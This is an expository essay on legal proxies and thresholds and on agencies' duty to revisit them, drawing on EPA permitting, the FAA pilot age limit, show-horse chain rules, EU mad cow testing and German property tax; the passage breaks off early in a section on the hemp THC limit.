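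But Breyer's exception leaves open where the new line should fall. EPA had chosen 100,000 tons, might have lowered that to 50,000 a few years later, and reserved the right to exempt some sources permanently. The majority's exception is definite, since a pollutant either counts towards the trigger or does not. Scalia wrote that he knew of no principle that would let an agency replace such a clear term. If Breyer's reading had prevailed, agencies could have argued for a new figure whenever a statutory threshold brought in too many small cases, and companies could no longer have relied on the published number. That seems a good enough reason to accept a reading that serves the statute's purpose less well, at least when the difference is small.

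The loss was small because plants that needed permits for other pollutants happened to emit most of the greenhouse gases. If the shares had been reversed, the majority's reading would have excluded 83% of the emissions and covered only 3%. The legal argument about numbers would have been just as strong, but the decision would have been much harder to defend. There would also have been a stronger case for asking Congress to let EPA update the threshold, which a single sentence in the Act could have done.

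### Stand-ins that an agency chooses

EPA has far more freedom when it picks the measure itself. Courts then apply *arbitrary-and-capricious review*, which requires an agency's decision to be reasoned and based on the evidence. Two decisions of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears most challenges to national air-pollution rules, show how closely a proxy must track what it stands in for. Both concern particulate matter, the fine solid particles and liquid droplets in dust, soot and smoke.

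Cement kilns emit toxic metals such as chromium. EPA limited particulate matter as a surrogate for all the metals that do not readily vaporise, instead of limiting each metal. In *National Lime Association v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000), the D.C. Circuit rejected the industry association's argument that this was unlawful.

Dust is a reasonable surrogate for metals in kiln emissions as long as the metals are in the dust, the equipment that captures the dust also captures the metals, and operators have no other way to reduce the metals, such as switching fuels, that a dust measurement would miss. The surrogate works even if the proportion of metal in the dust varies from kiln to kiln, because a dust limit makes every operator install equipment that catches whatever metal the dust contains.

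Mercury does not meet these conditions. Much of it leaves a kiln as vapour, which an ordinary dust filter does not catch. EPA had set no mercury limit for these kilns, and in the same decision the court held that this omission violated the plain language of the Act. The court later applied *National Lime* to copper smelters in an opinion by Roberts (2004).

EPA did worse in the D.C. Circuit's *American Trucking Associations, Inc. v. U.S. E.P.A* (1999), which concerned its national air-quality standards for fine and coarse particles. For fine particles, EPA adopted a new measure, PM2.5, which counts everything up to 2.5 micrometres across. For coarse particles, it kept an older one, PM10, which counts everything up to 10 micrometres and so includes the fine particles as well. According to EPA's summary of the decision, the judges found "ample support" for regulating coarse particles but thought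 PM10 "a poorly matched indicator" for them. They held that keeping PM10 alongside PM2.5 was arbitrary and capricious and vacated the PM10 standard, according to the digest in Environmental Law Reporter's *American Trucking Ass'n v. EPA*.

Suppose the PM10 limit, which covers fine and coarse particles together, is 50 units. A city with 40 units of fine particles breaks the limit once it has more than 10 units of coarse ones, while a rural area with 10 units of fine particles can have up to 40 units of coarse ones. The legal amount of coarse dust therefore depends on how much fine soot is in the air, even though a separate standard already limits the soot. In a kiln, the same filter catches the dust and the metals, so controlling one controls the other. But outdoors, coarse and fine particles often come from different sources, such as unpaved roads and car exhausts, so one can rise while the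 other falls.

The 1999 decision did not rule out PM10 for good. EPA used it again for coarse particles in a later revision, and industry groups sued, arguing in *The Industry Challenge to the Coarse Particulate Matter NAAQS* that the court had already vacated this indicator and that fine particles still distorted it. The D.C. Circuit (2009) upheld the standards. The court was judging EPA's reasons as well as its measure, so an agency that loses such a case can sometimes keep an imperfect stand-in by explaining it better. A better explanation could not have saved the 100,000-ton threshold in the Tailoring Rule, because Congress had already chosen the number. An agency that chooses its own stand-in may have to defend it again as the evidence changes, because it can have a duty to reconsider its own rules.

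### Greenhouse-gas permits in 2026

After *Utility Air*, EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration and Title V Permitting for Greenhouse Gases* removed the provisions that the courts had struck down. EPA's *Revisions to the Prevention of Significant Deterioration* (2016) then proposed a formal significance level for greenhouse gases at plants already in the programme. In February 2026, the working threshold was still 75,000 tons. Trinity Consultants' *EPA Recission of the 2009 Endangerment Finding is Final* (2026) explained that a construction permit covers a plant's greenhouse gases only if the plant already needs the permit because of another pollutant and its greenhouse gases exceed that amount.

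The same month, EPA withdrew the finding that had started the process. Its *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), which took effect on 20 April, also repealed every greenhouse-gas standard for cars and trucks. EPA now reads its power over vehicle emissions as covering only pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure. It also cited the major questions doctrine, which Scalia had used against it in 2014. The rule did not directly end the greenhouse-gas duty in construction permits. Foley & Lardner's *Trump Administration Repeals Endangerment Finding* notes that the rule repealed no limits for stationary sources under that programme, and Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Strikes at the Roots of Federal GHG Regulations* notes that EPA's separate findings for stationary sources and aircraft engines survived. In April, health and environmental groups and 24 state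 attorneys general petitioned EPA to reconsider, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program.

In September, EPA repealed most of the greenhouse-gas standards it had issued for power plants in 2024, which had relied heavily on capturing carbon dioxide and storing it underground. EPA (2026) put the savings at up to $310 billion and described the technology as unavailable at the necessary scale and pace. National Law Review's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules* (2026) reports that some standards for new plants remain, but EPA has proposed to repeal those as well. The partial repeal took effect on 16 November. Hassanein's *Split over EPA's proposal to drop greenhouse gas rules for power plants* reports that by then the proposal had drawn more than 165,000 comments and opponents had gone to court.

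These repeals matter for construction permits because the technology requirement covers each pollutant "subject to regulation" under the Act, the wording that gave EPA its partial victory in 2014. In 2011, standards for cars were enough to bring greenhouse gases into the permit programme. With the car standards gone, Trinity Consultants warns that greenhouse gases may no longer count as a regulated pollutant for these permits, although the power-plant standards might keep them in. If EPA repeals those too and the courts uphold the repeal, the duty to control greenhouse gases at large plants could lapse without any change to the permit thresholds.

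## Pilot retirement, show horses and an agency's duty to revisit its rules

EPA could not change the tonnage in the Clean Air Act because Congress had written it. An agency can change a number it set itself, so the dispute is over whether a court can make it reconsider. Airline pilots spent nearly fifty years trying to make one agency raise their mandatory retirement age. Animal-welfare campaigners had much more success in court when they wanted another agency to lower the weight limit for chains that trainers could fasten to show horses' legs.

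### The age-60 rule

In 1959 the new US aviation regulator, now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), barred airlines from using pilots aged 60 or over. The regulator wanted to prevent pilots from collapsing at the controls. Heart attacks and strokes became more common as men approached 60, and doctors could not predict which men would have one.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Professional Pilots Federation v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1997), Judge Douglas Ginsburg recounted how often the FAA had returned to the age-60 limit for pilots. In the early 1960s it began a study of whether tests could show which older pilots were still fit, but never finished it. In 1970 the pilots' union asked for individual testing, and the FAA replied that more medical examinations would not help because doctors lacked reliable warning signs. Congress then asked the National Institutes of Health, whose panel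 reported in 1981 that age 60 had "no special medical significance". The panel still recommended keeping the limit because nobody could identify the pilots who posed the greatest danger, but it also wanted a screened group to fly past 60 so that researchers could study them. The FAA considered letting a small group continue until 62, then dropped the idea in 1984 because it did not know how to choose them.

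By the 1990s the FAA also wanted the age limit to guard against subtle losses of memory, judgment and reaction speed. It never properly explained why a limit chosen with heart attacks in mind was also the right one for mental decline. For example, it cited the figure that one in ten people over 65 has Alzheimer's disease, which shows little about pilots of 61.

### The accident studies

No pilot over 60 flew for a major US airline, so researchers had to study pilots approaching 60 or older pilots in other kinds of flying. The courts described four main studies.

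| Study | Evidence | Finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight-time study, 1983 | Pilots in ten-year age groups | Substantially higher accident rate after 60 | Counted millions of nearly accident-free airline miles for younger pilots, while older pilots had none |
| Hilton Systems, 1993, for the FAA | Accidents from 1976 to 1988 | Slight fall in the rate as airline pilots neared 60 | No data on airline pilots over 60 |
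| Rebok and colleagues, 1999 | Airline and air-taxi pilots aged 43 to 60 | No significant age differences in the performance factors behind crashes | Stopped at 60 |
| *Chicago Tribune*, with the economist Ian Savage, 1999 | Airline accidents and incidents in the 1990s | Lower rate among pilots over 55 | An FAA reanalysis found errors and unclear data sources |

The studies are decent evidence that risk did not jump as pilots neared 60, but weaker evidence about risk after that age. Medical checks had already removed many unhealthy pilots, and senior pilots could choose better routes, so a low accident rate at 59 partly reflects which pilots were still flying and which routes they flew. Hilton's researchers concluded that the FAA could "cautiously" raise the limit to 63.

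### The argument that no test exists

In *The Age 60 Rule* (1995), the FAA rejected the Professional Pilots Federation's petition to repeal the limit. It also extended the limit to smaller commuter airlines but exempted their existing pilots for four years.

The FAA mainly argued that no test could replace the age limit. A simulator check can show how a pilot performs today but not whether he will have a stroke next month, and available tests could miss early mental decline. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission pointed to Boeing, which had let its company pilots fly until 63 under a settlement. But a Boeing representative told the FAA that the company's testing had given it no confidence that anyone could detect or predict dangerous age-related problems.

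The pilots replied that the FAA let younger pilots return to work after heart trouble or treatment for alcoholism, and asked why it could monitor a 45-year-old with a known heart condition but not a healthy 61-year-old. The FAA answered that doctors can design checks for a condition they have already found, whereas an older pilot might develop any of dozens. The D.C. Circuit accepted this argument by two votes to one. Judge Patricia Wald, dissenting, suggested that the FAA presume every older pilot has the conditions it worried about and run the tests it already used. Her approach works well for heart disease, the FAA's original concern, but less well for a decline that nobody has learned to measure.

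The pilots also complained that the FAA demanded evidence from airline pilots over 60 while barring anyone over 60 from being one. Ginsburg conceded that this looked like "something of a Catch-22", but he did not think a regulator should have to "periodically put his hand into the fire" to check that the danger remains. Preclearance under the Voting Rights Act had raised a similar problem.

Wald replied, persuasively, that some pilots over 60 were already flying. Foreign airlines employed them on flights into US airspace under an international treaty, commuter airlines did so until 1999, and some companies employed them on private flights. Studying these pilots would have added no risk, yet the FAA announced no plan to do so. In 1996 Congress barred federal accident investigators from spending money on research into the performance of pilots over 60.

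Accident counts alone would not have settled the matter, because accidents are so rare. Suppose younger airline pilots have one accident in every 10,000 years of flying, and 500 older pilots fly for three years. If the older pilots are equally safe, the chance of seeing no accidents is about 86%. If they are twice as dangerous, it is still about 74%. An official who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should, after seeing no accidents, still put the chance that older pilots are twice as dangerous at 46%. The fact that commuter pilots over 60 had no accidents between 1995 and 1999 is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Results from medical examinations and simulators would have been more useful.

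### Sixty-nine pilots and their doctors

Other pilots asked for individual exemptions. The possibility of an exemption made the age limit something like a rebuttable presumption in theory, but the FAA never granted one. In *Aman v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1988), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, sent one refusal back to the agency because it had dismissed the value of older pilots' experience. The FAA refused again with better reasons. In *Baker v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1990), the same court upheld that refusal because the pilots had no "persuasive statistical record" comparing risk by age.

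The strongest attempt came in the Seventh Circuit's *Yetman v. Garvey* (2001). By then the FAA would consider only petitions that proposed a new way of testing. Eight doctors examined 69 pilots with medical tests and CogScreen, a set of eleven computer tests of memory, attention and reaction time. The FAA had developed CogScreen and used it on younger pilots with known conditions. The doctors recommended exemptions for all 69 pilots.

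However, it never specified a failing score. It approved a 54-year-old who had done worse than 80% of a comparison group aged 55 to 70, and others whose results suggested a high probability of brain dysfunction. The court reasonably refused to trust a test with no defined failing score. The FAA added that no research yet supported a particular passing score, and that comparing older pilots with one another was beside the point because the demands of flying don't ease with age.

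Chief Judge Flaum wrote that the court might have thought the strict limit "better suited to 1959 than to 2001" if the choice had been its own. He also admitted that if the FAA had originally picked 50, pilots over 50 would have struggled to meet the agency's demands too. This seriously weakens the FAA's defence, because the lack of an individual test justifies having some age limit but supports 50 as well as it supports 60. Choosing the number requires evidence about how risk changes with age, and the FAA kept finding that evidence inadequate.

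### Congress moves the limit to 65

European regulators adopted a retirement age of 65 in 1999 without waiting for a perfect test. In the United States, a Senate committee approved a bill in the 107th Congress that would have raised the age to 63 and required a co-pilot under 60, according to UNC's *Case Overview, Airline Age 60 Rule*.

Pairing pilots in this way reduces the danger from a sudden collapse, even if no one can predict which pilot will collapse. If a pilot has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, spread evenly over all hours, the chance of a collapse during a particular ten-hour flight is about 1 in 88,000. If two such pilots' risks are independent, the chance that both collapse on that flight is about 1 in 8 billion. Pairing helps less with slow mental decline, because a pilot whose judgment has slipped may still be in command.

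The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, raised its pilot age limit to 65 in 2006, and the D.C. Circuit later wrote that institutional support for 60 had "dwindled" by then. The FAA was still refusing exemptions in May 2007, when a pilots' coalition told AIN (2007), an aviation news service, that about 100 pilots a month were being forced to retire. That December Congress raised the age to 65 by statute, so the FAA can no longer change it alone. Most pilots who had already turned 60 could return only as new hires, without their seniority.

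The debate has since shifted to raising the limit to 67. The House of Representatives voted for that age in 2023, but Congress left it out of the aviation law it passed in 2024. The International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, proposed 67 as the worldwide limit in 2025, but the UN aviation agency's assembly did not adopt it. If the United States acted alone, its pilots over 65 still could not fly to countries that enforce the international limit. Business Jet Traveler's *Does a Pilot's Age Matter?* (2026) argues, as the pilots did in the 1990s, that people underrate experience in the cockpit.

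### When the facts behind a rule disappear

American law lets anyone petition an agency to change or repeal a rule, and the agency must give reasons if it refuses. Challengers can use a petition to argue that a rule's proxy no longer matches the risk, since the deadline for suing over the original rule has usually passed by the time the facts change.

In 1972 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted cable-television rules that broadcasters, cable operators and copyright owners had agreed on. It had earlier preferred different rules, but accepted the compromise because it thought this would help Congress pass a new copyright law. Congress passed one in October 1976, and six weeks later the FCC rejected Henry Geller's petition to reconsider the rules, saying he had offered no evidence that would help it judge them. In *Geller v. Federal Communications Commission* (1979), the D.C.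 Circuit held that the rules' only justification had "long since evaporated" and that the FCC had to determine whether they still served the public. The court cited *Chastleton*, the Washington rent case, and reasoned that a regulation should be at least as vulnerable to changed facts as a statute.

The court had a closer example of drift in a proxy trigger in the limits on chain weights for show horses. Judges at shows for Tennessee walking horses prize a high-stepping gait. Some trainers produce it by *soring*, which means injuring a horse's forelegs so that it snatches its feet off the ground in pain. Congress set out to end soring in 1970. Inspectors struggled to prove that a particular horse was sore, partly because painkillers hid the signs, so the Agriculture Department also banned chains above a set weight. The limit was eight or ten ounces, depending on the horse's age, and a similar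 device called a roller could weigh up to fourteen ounces.

The department chose those weights after three test clinics seemed to show that lighter devices did no harm, and it commissioned a longer study at Auburn University. According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *American Horse Protection Association v. Lyng* (1987), the Auburn researchers found that ten-ounce chains caused bleeding, swelling and inflammation. On horses with old scars, eight-ounce chains and fourteen-ounce rollers caused raw wounds. Chains of two, four and six ounces did no harm.

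The department's lawyers had already warned in 1981 that the limits were undermining enforcement. Some of its administrative judges treated any lighter device as legal even if it made a horse sore, so the limits protected some of the offenders they were meant to catch. Officials drafted a ban on all chains in 1982, then shelved it to see whether the industry would police itself. In 1984 an official acknowledged an "apparent inconsistency" between the limits and the Auburn research, but the department still did nothing.

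In court the department offered two sentences from an official who had reviewed the studies and believed that the current rules were best, along with figures showing fewer alleged violations. Those figures were poor evidence, because officials who regard a ten-ounce chain as legal will not count the injuries it causes. Judge Williams held that the explanation was inadequate. Courts rarely overturn a refusal to make a rule, he wrote, but they should be more alert when the petition rests on "a radical change in its factual premises". The court told the department to explain its refusal or begin a new rulemaking, but did not order a new rule or decide whether the Auburn study was right.

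The case still led the trial court to order the department to reconsider its limits formally. The department settled on six ounces, the heaviest chain that Auburn had found harmless. A trial judge struck that limit down as too lenient, but the D.C. Circuit restored it in 1990. Campaigners kept pressing for a complete ban. The Humane Society Legislative Fund (2022), which took part in the litigation, reported a ruling that the department had improperly withdrawn a 2017 rule banning chains.

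### The radio preference that nobody had checked

The FCC went further wrong over radio licences. From 1965 it strongly preferred applicants whose owners would manage the station themselves, on the theory that they would respond better to the community. By the 1990s it scored each owner by a formula:

10,000 × (share of ownership) × (weekly hours ÷ 40)²

A lead of 1,250 points outweighed local knowledge and broadcasting experience. A sole owner who had spent a career in local radio and promised to work 36 hours a week scored 8,100 points and lost to a newcomer who promised 40.

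The FCC then weakened the link between this score and its purpose. From 1981 it ignored passive investors who promised not to interfere, and from 1982 it let winners sell their stations after a year. Susan Bechtel applied for a licence in Delaware with a signal that would reach 21% more people than the winner's, but she received no credit because she planned to hire a professional manager. In *Bechtel v. Federal Communications Commission* (1992), the D.C. Circuit held that the FCC had to answer her criticism. The court reasoned that an agency allowed to act on predictions must later check whether they came true.

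The FCC defended the preference again without producing evidence that it worked. In the D.C. Circuit's *Bechtel v. Federal Communications Commission* (1993), Judge Williams noted that the agency had had 28 years to find some. He held the preference unlawful and ordered the FCC to judge Bechtel's application without it. This remedy was unusually strong because the FCC had already failed once to answer her objections, and because the preference came from a policy statement, which an agency can issue without public comment but must defend whenever someone challenges it.

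A challenger therefore has to show that something the agency relied on no longer holds. New evidence that only makes the rule look unwise is usually not enough. If the challenge succeeds, the agency generally has to reconsider the rule and explain its decision, but it can keep the rule if its reasons are good enough.

### Why the horses did better than the pilots

The Agriculture Department had assumed that chains under its limit were harmless, and its own study contradicted this. The FAA had assumed only that nobody could tell which pilots over 60 were dangerous, and better medicine had not yet disproved that. The FAA had also answered its critics at length, after a public hearing and more than a thousand written comments, whereas the department had said almost nothing.

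The statutes also had different aims. Congress wanted to end soring, so a stricter chain limit served the law's purpose. But it had told the FAA to consider airlines' duty to provide the "highest possible degree of safety", and the pilots were asking the agency to accept a risk it could not measure. A court is understandably slower to force that kind of change.

Still, much of the difference came from how easily each side could get evidence. Auburn's researchers could put a ten-ounce chain on a horse and look at its leg. The age limit prevented the equivalent experiment on airline pilots, which was part of the reason it was harder to challenge. Wald's approach would have corrected for this with little downside, by requiring the FAA to collect whatever evidence it could get without putting more passengers at risk. She had sat on the 1992 *Bechtel* panel, and the duty to check old predictions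 seems to lead to the same requirement. It would not have obliged the FAA to let any more pilots fly past 60.

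## Mad cow disease and the duty to update rules in European law

American courts can make an agency explain why it keeps an outdated limit, but they seldom tell a legislature to revisit a statute. European courts, however, have held that lawmakers themselves have a duty to keep their rules up to date. The European Union's highest court set out that duty in 2006, in a dispute over cattle that German officials had destroyed to stop mad cow disease.

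### Age and shared feed as signs of infection

Mad cow disease, or bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), destroys the brains of cattle. Vets in the UK first diagnosed it in 1986. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2010) explains that the disease became an epidemic because farmers gave cattle feed made from the carcasses of other cattle and sheep, some of them infected. People who eat infected tissue can develop a fatal brain disease, variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease. The Commission put the average incubation period in cattle at six to eight years. Nobody could detect the infection early in a live animal, and the rapid laboratory tests used after slaughter worked only when the disease was well advanced.

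The EU's 2001 regulation on these diseases therefore relied on two proxies. One was age. Laboratories had to test all healthy cattle over 30 months old sent for slaughter, and all cattle over 24 months that had died on the farm or gone for emergency slaughter. Younger animals were unlikely to have reached the stage at which a test could detect infection.

The other proxy was shared origin. When an animal tested positive, officials had to destroy its *cohort*, meaning cattle that were born in the same herd within 12 months of its birth, or reared with it in their first year, and that might have eaten the same feed. The regulation originally required officials to destroy the whole herd, but the Commission made that optional before the regulation took effect, after scientific advisers said that removing the cohort would achieve largely the same result. The Pig Site's *Revised rules on the culling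 of animals potentially affected by BSE* (2004) reports that the EU later dropped whole-herd destruction from the rules.

Slaughterhouses also had to remove the brain, spinal cord and other risky organs from cattle, which the Commission considered the most important protection for consumers. An infected animal missed because of the age limit was therefore less dangerous.

### How the testing age rose

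EU countries recorded 2,167 cases of mad cow disease in 2001, 561 in 2005 and 67 in 2009, while testing between 7 and 11 million cattle a year. That is about one case per 3,900 tests in 2001 and one per 111,000 in 2009. Finding a case at a slaughterhouse cost €1.2 million in 2001 and €14 million in 2008.

The 30-month limit had also become a worse guide to infection. Most infected cattle had caught the disease as calves, before the EU banned the dangerous feed, and these animals were getting older. The ban was partial in 1994 and almost complete from 2001. In the 15 countries that belonged to the EU before 2004, the average age of infected cattle among healthy slaughtered animals rose from 76 months in 2001 to 95 months in 2004. A 40-month-old cow slaughtered in 2001 was born before the 2001 ban, but one slaughtered in 2009 was born years after it.

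A trigger based on date of birth would have raised the testing age automatically each year. If the EU had required tests only for cattle born before 2001, the youngest animals tested in 2009 would have been eight years old. The European Commission's *The TSE Roadmap 2* (2010) listed testing by date of birth among its options. But a 2001 cutoff would have excluded the sixty cases discussed by Ricci, Allende and colleagues (2017) in *Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE) cases born after the total feed ban*. An age limit covers such animals once they reach it, which is useful if some contaminated feed is still in circulation.

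The EU instead raised the age in steps. Before each increase, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which gives the EU scientific advice, estimated how many cases would go undetected as a result.

| From | Healthy slaughtered cattle that most EU countries had to test | EFSA's estimate of cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Over 30 months | – |
| January 2009 | Over 48 months | Fewer than one a year |
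| July 2011 | Over 72 months | Fewer than one a year |
| January 2013 | None | Fewer than one a year |

These estimates came from models, but British test results support them. The UK's agriculture department (Defra, 2011) reported that Great Britain had tested over 2 million healthy slaughtered cattle since November 2005 and found BSE in only two animals under 72 months old.

The last step depended instead on EFSA's calculation of how rare BSE could become before testers could no longer find it. The international standard is a 95% chance of detecting the disease if one adult animal in 100,000 has it. According to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 4 February 2013* (2013), tests on dead, sick and emergency-slaughtered cattle alone would have had a 95% chance of detecting BSE in 2011 even if only one animal in 5.4 million had been infected. Testing healthy cattle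 therefore added little.

Officials could relax the tests while keeping the feed ban, because the ban was preventing the disease and the tests were mainly measuring it. Congress lacked this advantage when it reviewed preclearance.

### Who could change the number

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, adopted the 2001 regulation. It let the Commission approve a lighter testing programme, without a new law, for any country that could show an improvement.

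Slovenia's case shows the procedure, which took just over a year. Slovenia applied in September 2008, EU inspectors checked its controls in January 2009, and EFSA published its opinion in April. A committee of national officials then approved the change, and the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 28 September 2009* (2009) raised Slovenia's limit to 48 months.

The Commission could also treat countries differently when the evidence differed. In December 2010 EFSA supported a limit of 72 months for 22 countries but not for the Czech Republic, Poland and Slovakia, where cases had come in two waves and the trend was unclear. Another year of data showed a significant decline there too. According to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 17 June 2011* (2011), officials dropped a draft the committee had already approved and wrote a new one that included all three.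 By then 25 of the 27 member states qualified. Bail-out from preclearance also released places one by one, but far more slowly.

BSE testing has kept shrinking. FoodNavigator's *Low incident rate of Transmissible Spongiform Encephalopathies across Europe* (2016) reported 1.4 million tests and five EU cases in 2015. In 2024 there were 956,398 tests and three cases, all of an atypical form that seems to arise spontaneously in older cattle. Some governments now think this is still too much testing. In the Council of the European Union's *BSE monitoring in Europe* (2026), Belgium and 11 other countries urged the Commission to move faster, and Belgium estimated that following international standards would cut its costs by 90%. EFSA advised in April 2026 that the EU should keep testing cattle that die on farms, but could raise the minimum age from 48 months to 60 or 72.

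The European Parliament's *Simplification and strengthening of food and feed safety requirements* (2025) summarises a Commission proposal that would, among other things, adapt BSE monitoring to new science. The Commission wants power to revise the regulation's annexes by *delegated act*, a measure it adopts itself but Parliament or the Council can block. The Commission has the same kind of power over the training-compute threshold in the EU's AI Act.

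### Fifty-two cattle in Mecklenburg

In January 2002 a slaughtered animal from a farm in north-eastern Germany owned by the company Agrarproduktion Staebelow tested positive for BSE. Officials identified two of the animal's offspring and 50 members of its cohort and ordered the slaughter of all 52. The company failed to stop the slaughter but continued its lawsuit because it feared another such order. A German court then asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the cohort rule was invalid because it was *disproportionate*, meaning more burdensome than its purpose justified.

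The company argued that removing risky organs already protected consumers, and that tests at slaughter would catch any infected animal. It also relied on German test results from 2001 and 2002, when testers found 80 infected animals among 5.35 million healthy slaughtered cattle and seven among 11,482 cattle destroyed because of a BSE case. The company's expert saw no significant difference between the two groups.

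That reading was wrong. Testers found seven cases among the destroyed animals, when the rate for healthy slaughtered cattle would have predicted about 0.2. Age may explain some of the gap, because cattle born around the same time as a sick animal are often old enough to test positive. Shared origin was still plainly a useful proxy, but it was extremely over-inclusive. More than 99.9% of the destroyed animals had no detectable infection, though some of them may have been in the early stages.

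The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Third Chamber) of 12 January 2006* (2006), usually called *Staebelow*, upheld the rule. Proportionality requires that a measure be suitable for its aim, that it be the least burdensome of the suitable options, and that its disadvantages not outweigh the aim. But lawmakers have wide discretion on complex scientific questions, so the judges intervene only if a measure is "manifestly inappropriate". The Court judged the lawmakers' predictions by what they knew when they adopted the rule. Tests could miss early infections, the full feed ban was only months old, and the EU compensated owners for their animals.

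The company had also argued that lawmakers must keep checking their rules against new science, and the Court agreed in principle. If new information changes the perception of a risk, or shows that a less restrictive measure could contain it, the institutions must "bring about an amendment to the rules". The Court placed this duty mainly on the Commission, because the Commission proposes EU laws.

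The duty follows from proportionality combined with the *precautionary principle*, which lets EU institutions act against a serious risk before they have proof. A lawmaker who justifies a harsh measure by uncertainty loses part of that justification when the uncertainty shrinks. If a milder measure would now work as well, the old one is no longer the least burdensome option.

In this case, the duty did not help the company. The EU's scientific advisers had reviewed the cohort rule on 11 January 2002, less than a month before the slaughter order, and confirmed that it still reduced the risk to people. The judges seem to have considered this because a rule that was proportionate when adopted might not be proportionate when officials apply it. If the advisers had changed their minds, a farmer in the same position would have had a much better case.

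By 2009 the case for the cohort rule was much weaker. Testers found two infected animals in EU cohorts in 2008 and none in 2009, and the Commission suggested letting farmers send cohort cattle for food if they tested negative. Since 2006 it had allowed countries to delay destroying these cattle until the end of their productive lives, but only Germany had asked to do so.

### How strictly the EU courts enforce the duty

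The Court of Justice has been more willing to recognise the duty than to enforce it. In a 2008 case, steelmakers complained that the EU's emissions trading scheme covered them but not makers of aluminium and plastics. The Court accepted this limited coverage as a first step in a new and complex scheme, but said lawmakers had to review it at reasonable intervals.

France lost a case from the opposite side, arguing that the Commission had gone too far in relaxing the rules for sheep and goats from flocks with scrapie, a disease related to BSE. The EU's General Court rejected the challenge in 2011, and the Court of Justice dismissed France's appeal in 2013. Light review therefore protects the Commission both when it keeps a trigger and when it loosens one. Officials have room to follow the science, but farmers get little help if officials do nothing.

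The Court is stricter when a proxy conflicts with equal treatment. An EU directive required insurers to charge men and women the same, but let countries exempt insurers that used sex as a proxy for risk. In 2011 the Court struck down the exemption because it could last indefinitely, and gave insurers until December 2012 to adjust.

### House values from 1964

Germany's constitution imposes a similar duty on the national legislature. In a 1978 case about a nuclear reactor, the Federal Constitutional Court held that lawmakers may have to reconsider a law if unforeseen developments undermine the basis for it. The court applied a much stricter test in a 2018 ruling on property tax.

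Towns in western Germany based property tax on official property values as of 1 January 1964. These values were meant to approximate market prices, and the law required a new valuation every six years. Parliament suspended the valuations and said in 1970 that a separate law would set the date of the next one, but it never passed that law. Here the proxy determined how much people paid rather than whether the law applied to them, but it became outdated in the same way.

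The Federal Constitutional Court's *Provisions on standard rateable values for assessing property tax are unconstitutional* (2018) explains that old values are not unlawful in themselves, because each owner would still pay the right share if every property had risen in value at the same rate. But suppose two houses in a town had the same official value in 1964, and one is now worth €600,000 and the other €200,000. Their owners still pay the same tax. The court found that such distortions had become widespread and were growing, and that the system had violated the constitutional right to equality since at least 2002.

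The government argued that valuing millions of properties is expensive and that the tax on each is fairly low, which would probably have satisfied an American court under rational-basis review. The Federal Constitutional Court (2018) held that no administrative burden, however heavy, justifies values that are generally unrealistic in relation to one another. It did not matter whether Parliament had knowingly accepted the problem or failed to notice it. In 1944 the US Supreme Court had counted Congress's inaction in favour of the filled-milk ban, but here Parliament's inaction made the law unconstitutional. The German judges also had an easier task, because Parliament's own six-year schedule showed how often the values needed updating.

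### A deadline or immediate invalidation

The court could have voided the property tax rules at once, as it did with the city of Konstanz's tax on second homes. That tax took a smaller share from people with more expensive homes, and the Federal Constitutional Court's *Sufficiently weighty factual reasons needed to justify degressive tax scale* (2014) reports that the judges struck down the byelaws outright. Voiding the property tax would have caused much bigger problems, because it raised almost €14 billion a year for towns across the country and many could not have balanced their budgets without it.

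The court therefore gave Parliament until 31 December 2019 to pass new rules. Towns could keep using the old values until then. If Parliament met the deadline, towns could use the old values for up to five more years while officials revalued every property, but not after 2024.

This delay hurt the people who had challenged the tax. Owners whose official values were too high compared with their neighbours' continued to overpay for more than six years, with no refund for the years since 2002. Immediate invalidation is fairer to them, but judges who can only void a law at once may refuse to find a violation if the consequences would be severe, and the law then stays as it is.

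The deadline also gave everyone who depended on the tax a reason to want a new law, because towns would have lost the revenue at the start of 2020 if Parliament had done nothing. When the US Supreme Court struck down the preclearance formula, by contrast, opponents of preclearance could keep their victory by doing nothing. A grace period would have delayed that result without giving them a reason to agree to a new formula.

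Parliament passed a reform in late 2019. Owners had to submit new valuation returns as of 1 January 2022, according to *The revaluation of properties for the purposes of the reformed property tax*, a guide by the property agency Tranio. The new values are still approximate. osna.fm's *German Federal Court Rules State Property Tax Laws Constitutional After Baden-Württemberg Victory* describes a Stuttgart couple who wanted a lower value because of traffic noise. The Federal Finance Court ruled against them, holding that lawmakers may use standard valuation rules to keep the tax simple to administer.

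## Hemp and a 0.3% limit that products were designed around

German property values became outdated because nobody revised them. The 0.3% limit that separates lawful hemp from marijuana in US law failed faster, because manufacturers worked out what it measured and made intoxicating products that met it.

Congress legalised hemp in the Agriculture Improvement Act of 2018 (the 2018 Farm Bill). Hemp and marijuana are the same species, *Cannabis sativa*, so Congress needed a way to tell them apart. It defined hemp as the plant, and anything derived from it, with no more than 0.3% delta-9 THC by dry weight. Delta-9 THC is the main compound in cannabis that makes people high, and its concentration was a proxy for how intoxicating the cannabis was. Cannabis above the limit remained marijuana, a controlled drug.

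### A botanist's dividing line

The figure comes from a 1976 paper on plant classification. The Canadian botanist Ernest Small and the American botanist Arthur Cronquist split *Cannabis sativa* into two subspecies at 0.3% THC and wrote that they had "arbitrarily" adopted that concentration. Small and Marcus recount in *Tetrahydrocannabinol Levels in Hemp (Cannabis sativa) Germplasm Resources* (2003) that the European Community, Canada and most of Australia then used the figure to decide which varieties farmers could grow.

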